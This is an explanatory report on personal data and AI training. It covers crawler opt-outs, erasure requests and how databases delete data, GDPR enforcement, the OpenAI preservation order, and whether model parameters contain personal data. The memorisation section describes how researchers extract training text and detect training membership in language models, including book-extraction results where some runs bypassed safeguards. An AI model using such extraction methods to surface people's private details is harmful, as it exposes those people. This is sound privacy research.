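Ana's forum post is on somebody else's website, where no chatbot setting reaches it. The usual way to refuse crawlers there is robots.txt, a text file that the owner puts at the top level of the site. Two lines are enough to turn away GPTBot, the crawler that OpenAI uses to collect training data:

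    User-agent: GPTBot
    Disallow: /

The first line names the crawler, and the second bars it from the whole site. A cooperative crawler downloads this file before anything else, looks for its own name or an asterisk, which stands for all crawlers, and skips any disallowed pages.

A robots.txt file cannot block crawlers, so the server will still send a page to any crawler that requests it. To enforce the rules, the site's owner must configure the server to reject certain visitors. Server logs show which pages each visitor fetched, so the owner can identify a crawler that gives its real name and ignores the rules. A crawler that poses as an ordinary browser is much harder to spot. Microsoft says it excludes sites that have opted out of training by industry-standard methods, but an outsider cannot confirm this from a site's own logs, because Microsoft could also obtain the pages from a web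 archive.

The site's owner controls the rule, and Ana cannot edit it. The owner may welcome crawlers because search engines bring visitors, or block them in order to sell the archive, as Reddit sells access to its users' posts. Blocking them then protects the forum's income, but the buyer still gets Ana's number. A new rule also doesn't affect copies that crawlers have already made, or other sites that repeat the post. A phone number is even easier to copy than the creative works discussed in *The insurmountable problems with generative AI opt-outs* (Newton-Rex, 2024), which argues that creators cannot opt out downstream copies of their work.

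Robots.txt tells crawlers which pages they may fetch, but gives site owners little control over how those pages are used afterwards. An owner may want a page to appear in search results but not in training data, so some companies use separate crawler names for different purposes. In 2025, a working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, began drafting signals that would let a site permit one use and refuse another. These signals would still depend on crawlers' cooperation, and would give no say to people whose data appears on sites they don't own.

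The Global Privacy Control is a browser setting that lets people ask each site they visit not to sell or share their data. Several US states require companies to honor these requests. Turning on the setting covers a person's future visits to a forum, but not posts that crawlers have already copied.

An opt-out registry is a shared list of items that people want to protect, which developers check their datasets against before training. Unlike robots.txt, a registry can catch copies on other websites, if the filter recognises them. Registries need developers to take part, and even a single company's tool can be hard to deliver. OpenAI promised a tool that would let creators choose whether their work goes into its training data, but missed its deadline. Evan Everist, a partner at the law firm Dorsey, objected that copyright owners need not tell others in advance not to infringe their work.

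An opt-out registry of phone numbers could expose the numbers it lists. To avoid publishing them, the operator could store a hash of each number, a code that a program can compute from the number but cannot directly reverse. Before checking a dataset, the program would strip spaces and punctuation from each number it found and hash the digits, so differences in formatting would not prevent a match. But there are few enough phone numbers that someone could hash all of them and find the ones on the list. The operator would have to keep the list private or add a secret key to the calculation, and developers would then have to send the operator their numbers to check.

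California's Delete Request and Opt-out Platform is a registry with legal force. It lets a resident send one request to every data broker registered in the state, according to Kraczon and Sherman. It does not cover developers that are not registered brokers.

People must send a separate objection form to each company. Google accepts requests to stop processing a person's data or to correct what Gemini says about them, under laws such as the GDPR. OpenAI's form, as quoted by Kraczon and Sherman, offers to "remove personal information from ChatGPT responses". This suppresses outputs, which a user could easily mistake for deletion. Kraczon and Sherman criticise OpenAI for not explaining plainly that it may already have scraped the person's data for training and will not remove it from its systems.

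A company also has to keep a record of objections. Spokeo, a website that sells profiles of people, warns that a listing it has removed may reappear when it receives new records, and asks people to keep checking. Similarly, an AI developer that deleted Ana's post without adding her number to a permanent exclusion list might collect the post again at its next crawl.

### Private messages and people who never agreed

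Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which leads the supervision of many global technology companies in the EU, announced on 4 December 2026 that several unnamed technology companies had dropped plans to train models on private messages. According to the *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools and AI model* (2026), the companies had intended to use email and direct messages obtained when users connected AI agents to their accounts. An AI agent is software that carries out tasks for a user, such as searching a mailbox and answering messages. The commission told the companies that training on private communications is a serious intrusion and does not comply with the GDPR.

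The main difficulty is that a message involves at least two people, and only one of them controls the account. Suppose Ana emails her brother about her diagnosis, and he connects an agent to his mailbox, so the agent can read her email. If his provider used such messages for training, the filter would check the permission flag on his account, and Ana would probably not know there was anything to refuse.

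A stricter filter could require permission from everyone in a conversation. But Ana may have no account with her brother's provider, so the filter would have no flag to read for her. The provider would have to ask her or treat a missing flag as a refusal, and the second option would exclude most people's email. Even if she agreed, her email might describe a third person. Leaving private messages out of training altogether, as the companies have in effect committed to do, avoids these problems.

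Before the announcement, Notebookcheck reported that OpenAI may train on information from connected apps, such as Gmail, when a personal account has training turned on. The commission supervises these companies under EU law, so users outside the EU cannot assume the same commitments protect them.

The commission also has commitments from several companies not to train on special category data, the GDPR's term for health and other sensitive information. Its talks on this and other issues continue. Health data is harder to exclude than private messages. Engineers can exclude mailbox data by checking its source, but they must recognise health data in ordinary conversation, where a sentence such as "my results came back and it isn't good" doesn't mention an illness.

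Private messages may be less protected when users give feedback. Suppose Ana's brother has turned Keep activity off. Gemini then cannot open his Gmail account, but he can still paste her email into a chat and ask for a summary. If he rates the answer, Google may collect the rating and his last 24 hours of chats, including the pasted email, and use them to develop its machine learning technologies. Human reviewers may also read them. Google last updated the terms that allow this in October 2026, and the commission did not say whether the companies' new commitments cover feedback.

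## Deleting the records

Opting out stops a company from using a person's data in future, but it doesn't remove the copies the company already holds. To have those deleted, the person has to request erasure. The company must then find every copy, delete it from each system that holds one and check that the deletion worked. This is difficult even for a company that trains no models, and deleting the records doesn't change the parameters of any model already trained on them.

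### Finding the copies and passing on the request

Ana's deletion request includes her email address, which the chatbot provider uses to look up her account number. The provider then uses that number to find her transcripts and any logs that recorded it. It is harder to find copies without the number, such as a support email in which she quoted the conversation or a spreadsheet that an engineer exported to trace a fault.

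In 2025, 32 European data protection authorities examined how organisations handle erasure requests, and 764 controllers answered their questionnaire. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the authorities, reported in *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) that some controllers could not locate all the relevant data because they had never mapped where they kept it. One assumed that the right to erasure did not cover emails. Others let people close their accounts but kept the data in internal systems and considered the request fulfilled.

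Even when engineers find a record, the database may block its deletion. Companies often use a phone number or email address as a primary key, the value that identifies a row in a table. Other tables repeat that value to refer to the row. If a taxi company identifies Ana by her phone number, every trip and receipt record contains it, and the database rejects a deletion that would leave those records referring to a missing row. Engineers can avoid this by using an arbitrary customer number as the key and storing the phone number in one place, where they can erase it.

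Outside contractors may have no function for deleting data on demand. Sun and colleagues describe one such contractor, used by the Danish municipality of Høje-Taastrup. Deletion can also be incomplete within a single company. Rebtel Networks agreed to erase a customer's email address but kept sending marketing emails to it because the deletion had not reached every system.

If a controller has made personal data public and must erase it, Article 17(2) of the GDPR also requires it to take reasonable steps to tell other controllers that the person wants their copies erased. If the forum has to erase Ana's post, it should notify the AI developers that copied the page, but it may not know who they are.

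### Deletes that only hide the data

Many systems delete lazily, hiding an item at once and removing it later. Elasticsearch, a widely used open-source search engine, marks a deleted document with a "tombstone" and stops returning it in search results. The text stays in the index files until the software merges them, at a time that depends on its workload and settings. Sun and colleagues traced where else a deleted document survives and wrote about 450 lines of Python to remove it.

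| Part of Elasticsearch | Purpose | How long deleted data stays | How the researchers removed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index structures | Fast search | Until the next merge | Forced a merge |
| Caches | Fast answers to repeated queries | Depends on the load | Emptied the whole cache |
| Transaction log | Recovery after a crash | Until the log is large enough to flush | Forced a flush |
| Snapshots (full backups) | Recovery after a hardware failure | No limit | Restored the snapshot on another server, deleted the data and made a new one |
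| Event logs | Monitoring | No limit | Edited the log files |

Sun and colleagues tested the program on 36 million posts (33 gigabytes) from the programming site Stack Overflow while a benchmark sent queries to the server. Emptying the cache cut the number of queries the server could handle to between 50% and 60% of normal. Speed recovered in 6 to 8 seconds as the cache refilled. Rewriting the snapshot took about 24 minutes, and the other steps took less than a second each. They tried deleting one document and then 1,000 at once, and recommend collecting deletion requests into nightly or weekly batches.

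These overheads are small, but the test used little data. If the time per snapshot grew in proportion to the data, a one-terabyte snapshot would take about 12 hours. A company that keeps 30 daily snapshots would have to rewrite all of them. The program also did not wipe the deleted data from the physical disks.

Deleting each item immediately instead slows a database continuously. Sun and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark in which two popular databases, Redis and PostgreSQL, slowed by up to 20% when they had to do this. The law does not specify which approach a company should choose.

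### Backups

A company needs an unaltered backup to recover from ransomware, so the EDPB accepts that changing backups may not always be advisable. In that case, it expects the organisation to keep track of erasure requests and apply them again to any system it restores. The record of requests should identify items by an account or record number, since a list that repeated Ana's health details would preserve the data it was meant to help erase.

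Half of the authorities that reported to the EDPB raised concerns about backups. Many controllers had no specific procedure and waited until a newer backup overwrote the old one, for example after a month. Others replaced the personal data with random characters, which keeps the file's structure intact. The EDPB has not yet explained what erasure "without undue delay" means for backups, but says it may issue guidance.

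### Building systems that can delete

A company can make erasure much easier by planning for it when it first stores the data, for example by tracking each item's lineage.

1. When a system first stores an item, it gives the item an identifier and records where it came from and whom it concerns.
2. Every program that copies or transforms data records which inputs produced which outputs.
3. When a request arrives, software starts from the person's items and follows these records forward to everything derived from them.
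4. Each system deletes its copy, or rebuilds the file without it, and confirms that it has finished.
5. The software retries any system that has not confirmed, and alerts an engineer if the deletion keeps failing.

The trail for Ana's forum post leads from the downloaded page through each later file to the models trained on it, so the developer knows which files to rebuild and which models to examine. It doesn't include copies made outside the recorded programs, like the engineer's spreadsheet. Labelling every item also takes computing power and storage, so companies tend to put it off until somebody makes a request, according to Sun and colleagues.

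Expiry times help delete copies that a search would miss. The system gives each record a deletion date when storing it, and a regular job removes records past their date. If every log of Ana's conversation expires after 30 days, the provider doesn't need to search old logs for her name. But regulators have penalised controllers for setting the wrong date. Elasticsearch once supported expiry times for individual documents but no longer does.

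A company can also make data unreadable by destroying its encryption key, without touching the copies. It encrypts each person's records with a separate key before writing them to disk, and keeps the keys in a small store outside the backups. When someone asks for erasure, the company destroys that person's key, which makes every encrypted copy unreadable, including those on old backup tapes. The computer scientists Dan Boneh and Richard Lipton proposed this method for backups in 1996.

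Destroying encryption keys works well for a user's stored transcript but poorly for training data. Training programs need readable text, so the cleaned and tokenised files are usually stored unencrypted or under one key for the whole dataset. A developer also cannot give each person in a web crawl their own key without knowing who they are. If the company backed up the keys with the data, restoring the backup restores both.

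Facebook handles deletion through shared software called DELF. Developers declare, for each type of data, what should happen when a linked item is deleted. For instance, deleting a post should delete its comments but not the commenters' accounts. DELF checks these declarations for mistakes and carries out the deletions, so each team does not have to write its own deletion code. Lethe, a research database, lets its operator choose how long deleted data may remain before the software physically removes it.

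Published time limits for deletion vary widely. Google Cloud guarantees that it will erase all copies within 180 days of a request, according to Sun and colleagues. OpenAI normally removes deleted chats from its systems within 30 days, according to its *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). The GDPR's one-month limit applies to replying to the request, and Sun and colleagues conclude from past decisions that the deletion itself may take longer.

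### What regulators have penalised

Sun and colleagues collected 4,206 GDPR enforcement decisions from the law's first five years, May 2018 to May 2023, and found 205 that cited the right to erasure. About 55% of these were warnings or criticism without a fine. The fines averaged €1.09 million, and the largest was €27.8 million, against the Italian telecoms company TIM.

The lead author, a computer scientist, read each decision and noted why the controller had failed. She found two reasons in 18% of the decisions and three in 1.5%. She then matched each reason to one of four tasks: dealing with the requester, deciding whether to grant the request, erasing data from the systems that process it, and erasing it from the systems that store it. Her two co-authors, one of them a law scholar, independently coded a random 10% of the decisions and reached essentially the same results.

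Most failures happened before anyone tried to delete the data. In 49% of the decisions, the controller had mishandled its dealings with the person, and in 37% it had mishandled the decision on whether to grant the request. The controller never replied in 54 cases and replied late in 25. Only 15 cases involved systems that did not support deletion properly, and three involved database keys and similar constraints. In 17 cases, the controller claimed to have erased the data but had done nothing.

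These figures cover only failures that were caught, so they probably understate the technical ones. A person notices when a company ignores an email but cannot see a copy left in a backup or cache, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that regulators find ignored requests more easily.

Sun and colleagues also drew from the decisions six common engineering habits that serve a purpose elsewhere but obstruct erasure.

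| Habit | How it obstructs erasure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Using personal data as a primary key | The database blocks the deletion | Carrefour, the French retailer, fined €2.25 million after it had to work around its own database |
| Anonymising instead of deleting | Remaining details can identify the person again | A Danish taxi company that kept 9 million ride records |
| Leaving personal data untagged | Nobody can find one person's items | Clearview AI |
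| Deleting to the wrong depth | The data survives in some systems, or the request travels too far | Brico Privé, a French online shop, which only deactivated accounts; Google, which told websites when it had removed links to them |
| Logging without limits | The logs preserve what the company erased | A Belgian controller that kept too much detail about erasure requests |
| Demanding too much proof of identity | People give up, or hand over more data | Groupon and Twitter, which required national ID |

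Anonymising records is still common. Several authorities told the EDPB that controllers did this instead of deleting them, and sometimes only masked part of the data or replaced names with codes. Such records remain personal data if someone can still link them to the person.

Sun and colleagues tested whether past decisions could help companies avoid violations by examining the 40 erasure decisions of the following year. All 40 fitted existing categories, and 32 closely matched an earlier case, so they estimate that companies could have avoided 80% of the violations by studying precedent. That is optimistic, because companies that ignore emailed requests are unlikely to study enforcement decisions, but few of the technical mistakes were new.

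### Finding a person in a scraped dataset

Clearview AI, an American company, sells a search engine for faces, mainly to police. The company had collected more than 20 billion images from public websites, according to *Restricted Committee Deliberation No. SAN-2022-019 of 17 October 2022 concerning CLEARVIEW AI* (2022) by the CNIL, the French data protection regulator. Clearview's software describes each face with a set of numbers called a template. When a customer uploads a photo, the software calculates its template and returns images with similar templates, along with the addresses of the pages they came from.

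Clearview did not tag its images with the names of the people in them, so it cannot find someone's pictures by name. The person has to send a photo of their face, which gives the company more of the biometric data they want removed. One French woman asked for access to her data through a representative. Clearview asked for a photo and an identity document, although she had already sent a photo and enough information to identify her, and it answered only after seven letters and more than four months.

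Even a company willing to delete someone's photos would have trouble doing so. It has to decide how similar two face templates must be to count as the same person. If it sets a strict threshold, it misses old or blurred photos. If it sets a loose one, it may delete a stranger's photos, or reveal them to the person who made the request. To avoid collecting that person's photos again, it must also recognise their face in the next crawl, which means keeping their template after erasing everything else.

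The French regulator, the CNIL, fined Clearview €20 million mostly because it had no legal basis for collecting the images, handled access requests badly, left an erasure request unanswered and refused to cooperate. Sun and colleagues write that regulators fined Clearview for being unable to identify a person's photos, but that was not the main basis for the French decision. The decision therefore did not settle what a company owes someone whose photos it has honestly tried and failed to find.

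The CNIL also ordered Clearview to stop collecting data on people in France without a legal basis, and threatened a penalty of €100,000 a day. Hoan Ton-That, then the chief executive, said that the company could not determine who in its database lived in France and that the GDPR did not apply to it, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview denies jurisdiction of French regulator in response to €20M fine*. The CNIL imposed a penalty payment in April 2023, according to the EDPB's *Facial recognition* (2023). In Britain, the Upper Tribunal largely sided with the ICO in October 2025, but has since allowed Clearview to take the case to the Court of Appeal, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025).

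Text is easier to search than faces when it contains something distinctive. A developer can look for Ana's phone number in a web crawl, allowing for different spacing, and be fairly sure that any match is hers. Her first name would match thousands of strangers, and a reply that refers to her only as "the woman who sold me the bike" contains nothing to search for.

### Search indexes and chatbot memory

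Deletion is easiest where a chatbot looks information up while answering, because the software can stop supplying it. Many chatbots search an index of documents. To build the index, a program splits each document into passages and calculates an embedding for each, which is a list of numbers that represents the passage's meaning. When a user asks a question, the software finds passages with embeddings similar to the question's and places their text in the model's input.

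To remove Ana's post from such an index, engineers delete the passages, their embeddings and any cached answers that used them. The embeddings are derived from her text, and *Forgetting by Design* (Guy and Boonthum-Denecke, 2026) lists them among the places where personal data can survive the deletion of the original. After the deletion, new answers can no longer draw on the post through the index, and the model does not need retraining. The index may delete lazily, as Elasticsearch does, so the text can remain on disk for some time after it stops appearing in answers.

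The engineers must also keep the post from returning. They can exclude the forum page's address when they refresh the index from the web, and block it for chatbots that open web pages directly.

When a user deletes a note from a chatbot's memory, such as one about a diagnosis, the software stops adding it to the model's input, and new conversations start without it. A conversation already under way may still contain the note in its earlier input.

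The note and the transcript are separate records, so deleting the transcript leaves the note in place. If Ana deletes only the note, a system that searches past chats can find the diagnosis again in the transcript or write a new note about it. A provider could solve this by recording which conversation produced each note and offering to delete both together.

### When the law requires a company to keep data

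Some legal duties to keep data override a person's request to delete it. Danish betting law, for example, requires bookmakers to keep betting records for five years. Bet365 was therefore entitled to refuse an erasure request, but the regulator still criticised it for not explaining the refusal.

In 2025, a court order overrode deletion for a large share of ChatGPT's users. The New York Times had sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 for training on its articles without permission. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", as quoted on programmer Simon Willison's blog. The plaintiffs wanted the logs because they might show ChatGPT reproducing news articles. Days later, the judge refused to narrow the order, according to *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For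 Companies*, an analysis by the law firm Duane Morris.

The order covered Free, Plus, Pro and Team accounts, as well as most business customers using OpenAI's API. It did not cover Enterprise and Edu customers, or those whose contracts meant OpenAI stored nothing. If a user covered by the order deleted a chat in June 2025, it disappeared from their history, but OpenAI kept a copy. The company said it stored these copies separately and only a small legal and security team could open them.

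The GDPR lets a company refuse a European user's deletion request when it has a legal obligation to keep the data, but only if that obligation comes from EU or member state law. An American court order does not qualify. OpenAI could perhaps have relied on the separate exception for legal claims, but it said only that it had to follow the law and was challenging the order.

The two sides later agreed to end the arrangement. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), dated 9 October, ended the general duty to keep newly deleted chats as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already preserved, except for chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to a list of websites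 that the news organisations had named, wherever the users were. On 22 October, OpenAI said it still held the remaining data from April to September 2025.

OpenAI also had to give the plaintiffs 20 million older chats, randomly sampled from December 2022 to November 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). The company objected on privacy grounds, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that Judge Wang had relied on three safeguards: a sample far smaller than the tens of billions of existing logs, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order limiting how the parties could use the chats. Removing names protects health conversations less well, because a rare illness and a home town might be enough to identify someone.

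In March 2026, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs. The logs dated from before OpenAI installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from repeating protected books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

In July 2026, the news organisations asked the court to penalise OpenAI, alleging that it had deleted chat logs and concealed for two years that it had tools to search its training data and outputs for their articles (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false" and said the newspapers were invading its users' privacy (AsiaOne, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*, 2026). If OpenAI does have such tools, it could presumably also use them to look for a phone number. In early November, the publishers were still waiting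 for a ruling on whether the case could be decided without a trial (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

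## Whether a trained model contains personal data

A company that deletes every copy of a user's forum post still has the models it trained on that post. The user's rights over those models depend on whether their parameters contain personal data. Researchers can measure how much of a person's text a model retains and whether anyone can extract it. Whether the parameters then count as personal data is a legal question on which European regulators have disagreed.

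### Memorisation, extraction and membership inference

A model has memorised a passage if training encoded that particular passage in its parameters, so that the model gives it a very high probability. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) uses this definition and treats extraction as a further step, in which someone gets the model to reproduce the passage. Extraction is therefore evidence of memorisation, but a model may also have memorised text that nobody has extracted. In membership inference, the tester already has a passage and tries to tell whether the model was trained on it, so the test recovers no text.

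Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, describe the usual test for extraction. The tester takes 100 tokens of known training text, gives the model the first 50 and counts a success if it writes the other 50 exactly. A single attempt can miss memorised text, because chatbots usually choose each token partly at random. A finer measure uses the probability p of the whole continuation:

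p = P(token 1 | prefix) × P(token 2 | prefix, token 1) × … × P(token 50 | everything before it)

chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A model that gives each correct token a 90% probability has only about a 0.5% chance of reproducing a 50-token passage in one attempt, but someone who tried 450 times would have about a 90% chance of seeing it at least once. A phone number is only a few tokens long, so at the same probability per token the model is much more likely to reproduce it in full.

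Membership tests rely on models predicting text they trained on slightly better than other text. Good prediction alone proves little, because some passages are easy for any model to predict. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) therefore trained 128 comparison models for each test, some with the passage in their training data and some without it. They then checked which group's prediction errors were closer to the target model's.

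The tester decides how strong the resemblance must be to flag a passage. The true positive rate is the share of training passages that the test flags, and the false positive rate is the share of other passages that it flags. Researchers often fix the false positive rate at a low value such as 1% and report the true positive rate at that threshold. They also report the AUC, which is the probability that a random training passage scores higher than a random outside one, where random guessing would give 0.5.

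A low false positive rate matters because most passages anyone might test were never in the training data. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) examined fine-tuned models, the relevant case for Ana's conversation. On one dataset, its method found 19.8% of the training passages at a 1% false positive rate, more than twice as many as the next best method. If a tester used it on 1,000 conversations, ten of which were in the training data, it would flag about two of those ten and about ten of the others, so about five out of six flagged conversations would not have been in the training data. On another dataset, it found only 2.6% of the training passages at a 0.1% false positive rate.

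Membership in the training data can be sensitive even if nobody can extract the text. If a clinic fine-tuned a model on messages from its diabetes patients, proof that Ana's messages were included would reveal her diagnosis. Auditors can also use membership tests to check whether a company has deleted someone's data.

### How much large models give back

Researchers extracted personal details from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, in 2021 and passages of training data from ChatGPT in 2023. Ahmed and colleagues tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. Their best run for each model recovered between 4.0% (GPT-4.1) and 95.8% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) of the first Harry Potter book nearly word for word. They recovered 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from Grok 3 without trying to bypass the models' safeguards. Most of the experiments, which covered eleven copyrighted books, recovered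 10% or less.

These results show that a commercial chatbot can contain very long passages of its training text, but they are weak evidence that it contains text about private people, because copies and quotations of a famous novel are all over the web, whereas Ana's advert may be on one page. Newer models may also behave differently.

Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, come closer to her case. They searched the Pile, an open training dataset of 383 billion tokens, for email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses (numbers that identify devices on the internet), and checked a sample of the matches by hand, which gave them 483 genuine items. They then gave the Pythia models, which are open and were trained on the Pile, up to 80 tokens of the text before each item and had them generate the most likely continuation.

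| Type of item | Share that the largest model repeated exactly |
|---|---|
| Email addresses | 19.6% |
| IP addresses | 14.2% |
| US phone numbers | 3.3% |
| US phone numbers with the country code | 4.9% |
| All items | 13.6% |

The phone number percentages correspond to only two of 61 numbers without the country code and four of 81 with it. These cases show that models sometimes memorise phone numbers, but they are too few to estimate the rate closely. The largest model tested had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Developers of commercial models rarely publish their training data, so outsiders usually cannot repeat the test on those models.

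Membership inference also works poorly on normally trained models. Hayes and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models of up to a billion parameters, on up to 50 million documents each. When a model made one pass through an amount of data suited to its size, the attack's AUC stayed below 0.7. Their method is one of the strongest known, and few testers could afford to train so many comparison models for a commercial system.

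They also found that a passage can be detectable without being extractable. Of the 1,000 passages that the test ranked as most likely to be training data for one model, 713 were. The easiest of these to extract had about a 1 in 100,000 chance of being produced on each attempt, so a 90% chance of success would take some 230,000 attempts. Evidence that a model resists either extraction or membership inference therefore doesn't show that it resists the other.

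### What raises memorisation

Passages are easier to detect when a model trains on them more than once. Hayes and colleagues trained one small model on a single pass through a dataset and another, for the same number of steps, on two passes through half of it. The AUC was 0.620 for the first and 0.744 for the second. Passages seen late in training were also easier to detect than earlier ones, which suggests that models partly forget what they saw earlier.

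Larger models generally memorise more. Of the Pythia models that Subramani and colleagues tested, the smallest repeated 2.7% of the personal details and the largest 13.6%, although phone numbers did not follow the trend. Larger models were more vulnerable to membership inference only when the dataset stayed the same. When Hayes and colleagues gave larger models proportionately more data, as developers usually do, the attack's AUC was 0.699 for a model with 85 million parameters and 0.553 for one with a billion.

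Unusual text is also more exposed. The passages Hayes and colleagues found easiest to detect tended to be longer and contain rarer words. A model can predict an ordinary sentence from general patterns, but it can only get an arbitrary string right by storing it. Strings that are both arbitrary and repeated, such as a phone number at the foot of every page of a website, are the most exposed. Ana's number is arbitrary, but it probably appears only in her post and perhaps a few replies that quote it.

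A developer cannot reliably identify the personal details at risk by counting how often they occur. In one dataset in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026), the personal details in document headers were among the most frequent, but the models memorised them only at about ten times the original learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. Extraction rates also differed between languages, even though the models had trained on the same data.

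### Stored, guessed, supplied or deduced

A chatbot can print Ana's phone number without having memorised it. The number may have been in its input, either from a web search or because a user pasted her advert into the chat. The chatbot could also have guessed, although a full phone number is very hard to guess. The area code can be worked out from the town, and Pythia models got area codes right five times as often as whole numbers. But the remaining seven digits allow up to ten million combinations.

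Email addresses are much easier to guess. If the text mentions Ana's full name and her employer, a model can often get her address right by combining them in the usual format. Some of the addresses Pythia repeated may therefore be correct guesses. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026) tries to account for this by controlling for clues in the prompt. It also separates details a model gives when asked about a particular person from those it gives in reply to a general request, such as one for phone numbers.

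Models also invent email addresses, so counting every string that looks like one overstates the leak. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) counted only addresses that matched the training data. The study prompted GPT-J, an older open model with 6 billion parameters, 5,000 times with a blank email header. On average, the replies contained 374 different addresses from the emails of Enron, the collapsed energy company, which were in the model's training data. The prompts did not contain these addresses, and guesswork is unlikely to explain so many matches.

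A model may also deduce something about Ana that nobody wrote down. Suppose she asked on a forum whether metformin upsets the stomach. A chatbot that reads the question could tell a user that she probably has type 2 diabetes, because it has learned from medical texts and other patients what the drug is for. It might be wrong, since doctors also prescribe metformin for other conditions. Removing everything Ana wrote from the training data would not prevent the deduction.

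| Source of the answer | How an engineer could tell | Effect of retraining without Ana's post |
|---|---|---|
| The model stored it | A model trained without the post can't produce it | The answer disappears, unless other pages repeat it |
| The model guessed it | A model trained without the post does equally well | None |
| The input supplied it | It appears in the prompt, search results or memory note | None |
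| The model deduced it | It reaches the same conclusion about an invented person with the same details | None |

The GDPR can apply to the answer in all four cases, because information about a person counts as personal data whether or not it is correct. The Court of Justice held in 2022 that data also counts as sensitive if it reveals sensitive information only indirectly. But only the stored number gives Ana a reason to claim that the parameters themselves contain her data.

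### The case that parameters are not personal data

In July 2024, the Hamburg data protection authority published a discussion paper arguing that large language models contain no personal data.

1. Information is personal data only if it relates to someone whom the holder, or somebody else, could identify by means they are reasonably likely to use.
2. Training breaks text into tokens and keeps only numerical relationships between them.
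3. A token or a parameter does not relate to any particular person.
4. A correct personal detail in an output does not prove that the model stored it, and extracting training data takes more effort than anyone is reasonably likely to spend.
5. Storing a model is therefore not processing personal data, and people's rights of access, correction and erasure do not extend to the model itself.

The authority accepted that the GDPR applies to training, to what users type and to what the system outputs. But in its view, a company may lawfully use a model that someone else trained unlawfully.

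The fact that no single parameter relates to a person is weak evidence that the whole model contains no personal data. No single byte of a compressed file of medical records relates to a patient, but the file is plainly personal data. A compressed file returns everything exactly, while a model returns only some of its training text, unpredictably and mixed with inventions. This shows that a model holds less than a database does, not that it holds nothing. If someone extracts a long passage that the model could not have produced by coincidence, the model must have stored it, because "there is nowhere else it could be," as the researchers Cooper and Grimmelmann put it in a line quoted in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025).

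The claim about effort is empirical, and the evidence is mixed. Collecting the Enron addresses took only ordinary prompts, with no special knowledge or access. But Subramani and colleagues gave each model the exact words that came before the personal detail. Anyone who has the words before Ana's number usually has the page with the number on it, so they would learn nothing new from extracting it. The exception is when the page has since been taken down, as happens when someone has a post erased.

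### Tests based on what comes out

The EDPB took a different view in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024 at the request of the Irish regulator. It said that authorities cannot assume a model trained on personal data is anonymous, and must judge each model separately. A model counts as anonymous only if, for every data subject, there is an insignificant likelihood both of extracting their personal data directly from the model and of obtaining it through queries, even unintentionally. The assessment covers all the means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

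Because the test must be met for every data subject, a low average rate of memorisation isn't enough. Pythia repeated 66 of the personal details, one in seven, and it would be hard to call the likelihood insignificant for the people they belonged to. The EDPB gave no figure for "insignificant", so a developer cannot know in advance which test results would satisfy a regulator. It listed relevant evidence, including how the developer selected and filtered the data, whether it used training methods that limit memorisation, and how well the model withstood extraction and membership tests. A developer without adequate documentation may be unable to show that its model is anonymous.

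Under the opinion, a company that deploys somebody else's model should check whether the developer trained it unlawfully, and check more carefully if the model still contains personal data. If the model is truly anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to running it, and unlawful training does not make its later use unlawful. The opinion guides national authorities but does not bind the courts.

California's definition also depends on outputs. Under AB 1008, a 2024 amendment that took effect in January 2025, personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information". The wording does not require that the system memorised anything, so it could arguably cover a chatbot that only looks people up on the web. It also does not explain what a business must do to delete information from a model. Ana's health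 conversation could fall under the amendment, but the state's exclusion for public information would probably still leave out her phone number.

### Rulings and proposals since 2024

The Munich Regional Court has since accepted that a model can contain a copy of its training text. In GEMA v. OpenAI, it ruled in November 2025 that both the song lyrics a model outputs and the lyrics memorised in its parameters can infringe copyright. The ruling was under appeal in January 2026, according to Ahmed and colleagues. Copyright does not depend on whether text relates to an identifiable person, so the decision does not settle the GDPR question. But it weakens the argument that a model no longer contains text that has been split into tokens and parameters.

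Another ruling may help developers. In September 2025, the Court of Justice decided a case between the EU's data protection supervisor and the Single Resolution Board, which deals with failing banks. It held that pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names, is not necessarily personal data for a recipient who has no means of identifying the people. A company that only runs a model could argue that it is such a recipient. That argument would be less convincing for something like Ana's phone number, since anyone who sees it can call her.

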